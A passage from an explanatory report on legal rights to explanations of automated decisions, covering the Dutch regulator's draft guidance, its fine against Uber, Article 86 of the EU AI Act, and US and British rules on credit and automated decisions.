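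In the draft, the AP also recommends giving a short overview first, with more detail for people who want it. Citing an Amsterdam court, it advises companies to avoid vague words such as "may" and "possibly". According to PPC Land, it rejects an explanation that attributes a high score to "FEAT_1_V.0.1" and prefers one stating that the amount requested had the greatest effect on the refusal. Companies normally have a month to respond to a request, or up to three months in complex cases.

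The AP ranks models by how easily people can explain them. The easiest are linear, have few interacting factors, and have outputs that always move in the same direction when a given input increases. The loan formula's interaction makes it non-linear, but it meets the other two conditions and is easy to follow. For more complex models, the AP discusses SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. It also cites a study which found that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it, so companies may have to add other information.

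The AP knows of no technique that sufficiently explains the decisions of opaque models. It wants companies to establish, before deploying such a model, whether they will be able to explain its decisions. A language model's explanation of its own answer does not count as a sufficient explanation. For example, a model may justify its answer that the square root of 9 is 3 by adding that 3 times 3 is 9, but this does not describe how it computed the answer.

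Under the Mondaq article's interpretation, this may make it practically impossible to use an opaque language model lawfully for fully automated decisions. The AP's conclusion would then be similar to Rudin's, but only for decisions without meaningful human involvement. The draft is one regulator's interpretation, and courts may disagree. Public comments closed on 26 May. The AP planned to publish the guidance later in the year, according to CPDP's conference announcement, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

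The underlying law may change too. PPC Land reported in April 2026 that proposals in the EU's Digital Omnibus package would alter the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The Dutch government had warned that some of the amendments would undermine basic principles of data protection.

### The Uber fine

The AP has also punished automated decisions under the existing law. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber is the platform company described earlier that deactivated accounts without human review. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the case began in 2020, when a human rights association complained on behalf of drivers to CNIL, the French data protection authority. The AP found that deactivations for suspected fraud were temporary, but some for low ratings were permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

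According to Euronext, Uber disputes the findings, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that the fine is almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 and that the company has appealed.

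The largest issue was the lack of human involvement, and a clearer explanation would not have made up for it. A driver who understood that he had lost his account because his average rating fell below a limit would still have a right to ask a person to consider why his ratings were low. The AP had imposed a separate and much smaller fine of €10 million on Uber in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly.

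These rights do little for people who don't know about a decision or about their rights. PPC Land reports an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents in which nearly two in five did not know they could ask for human intervention. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) describes an AP investigation of 29 debt collection agencies, some of which made fully automated decisions. Agencies used AI to gather information about debtors, including their social media activity, and to estimate the chance of collecting the money. The AP believes that unlawful automated decisions are probably already widespread in the industry. Debtors who don't know about such an estimate are unlikely to ask for an explanation of it.

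### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right described above applies only to fully automated decisions, but many lenders and employers use AI just to advise the person who decides. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these decisions. Someone significantly harmed by a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

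It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system. Until a court or the Commission clarifies this, a person refused a loan by a fully automated system can more safely rely on the GDPR.

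Some national laws already cover decisions in which AI only assists. In France, a public body that uses an algorithm to help make a decision about someone must, on request, disclose how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, and how it weighted the factors in that person's case. This law dates from 2016 and does not apply to private lenders.

### Rules in the United States and Britain

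US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an adverse-action notice must state the specific principal reasons. Lenders cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet internal standards. The official interpretation suggests generally listing no more than four reasons, and lenders often choose them from standard codes.

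Such a notice is narrower than an explanation under the CJEU's ruling. The loan applicant's notice could list high debt and a missed payment without explaining that removing either one would have led to approval. It could also list her short history, even though a longer one would not have helped.

New state rules on automated decisions begin in 2027, and some require an explanation of the individual decision. The Mondaq article explains that California's rules apply when a system substantially replaces human judgment, while Colorado's and Connecticut's can also apply after a genuine human review if the system materially influenced the decision. Colorado's law, SB 26-189, replaced the state's earlier AI Act, and Connecticut's covers employment. The rules also contain exceptions, so people's rights will differ from state to state. Nobody yet knows how regulators will enforce the rules.

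Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions. According to Mills & Reeve, a 2025 law allows companies to make such decisions on the basis of their own legitimate interests, which the EU does not permit. Companies must still tell people about these decisions and let them get a human review.

The US and EU laws that Mondaq surveys generally do not require companies to disclose source code or model weights, or to reconstruct every step of a calculation. A company that cannot fully explain an output can still disclose the data and model version it used, the policies it followed, how it tested the model and how to get a human review.
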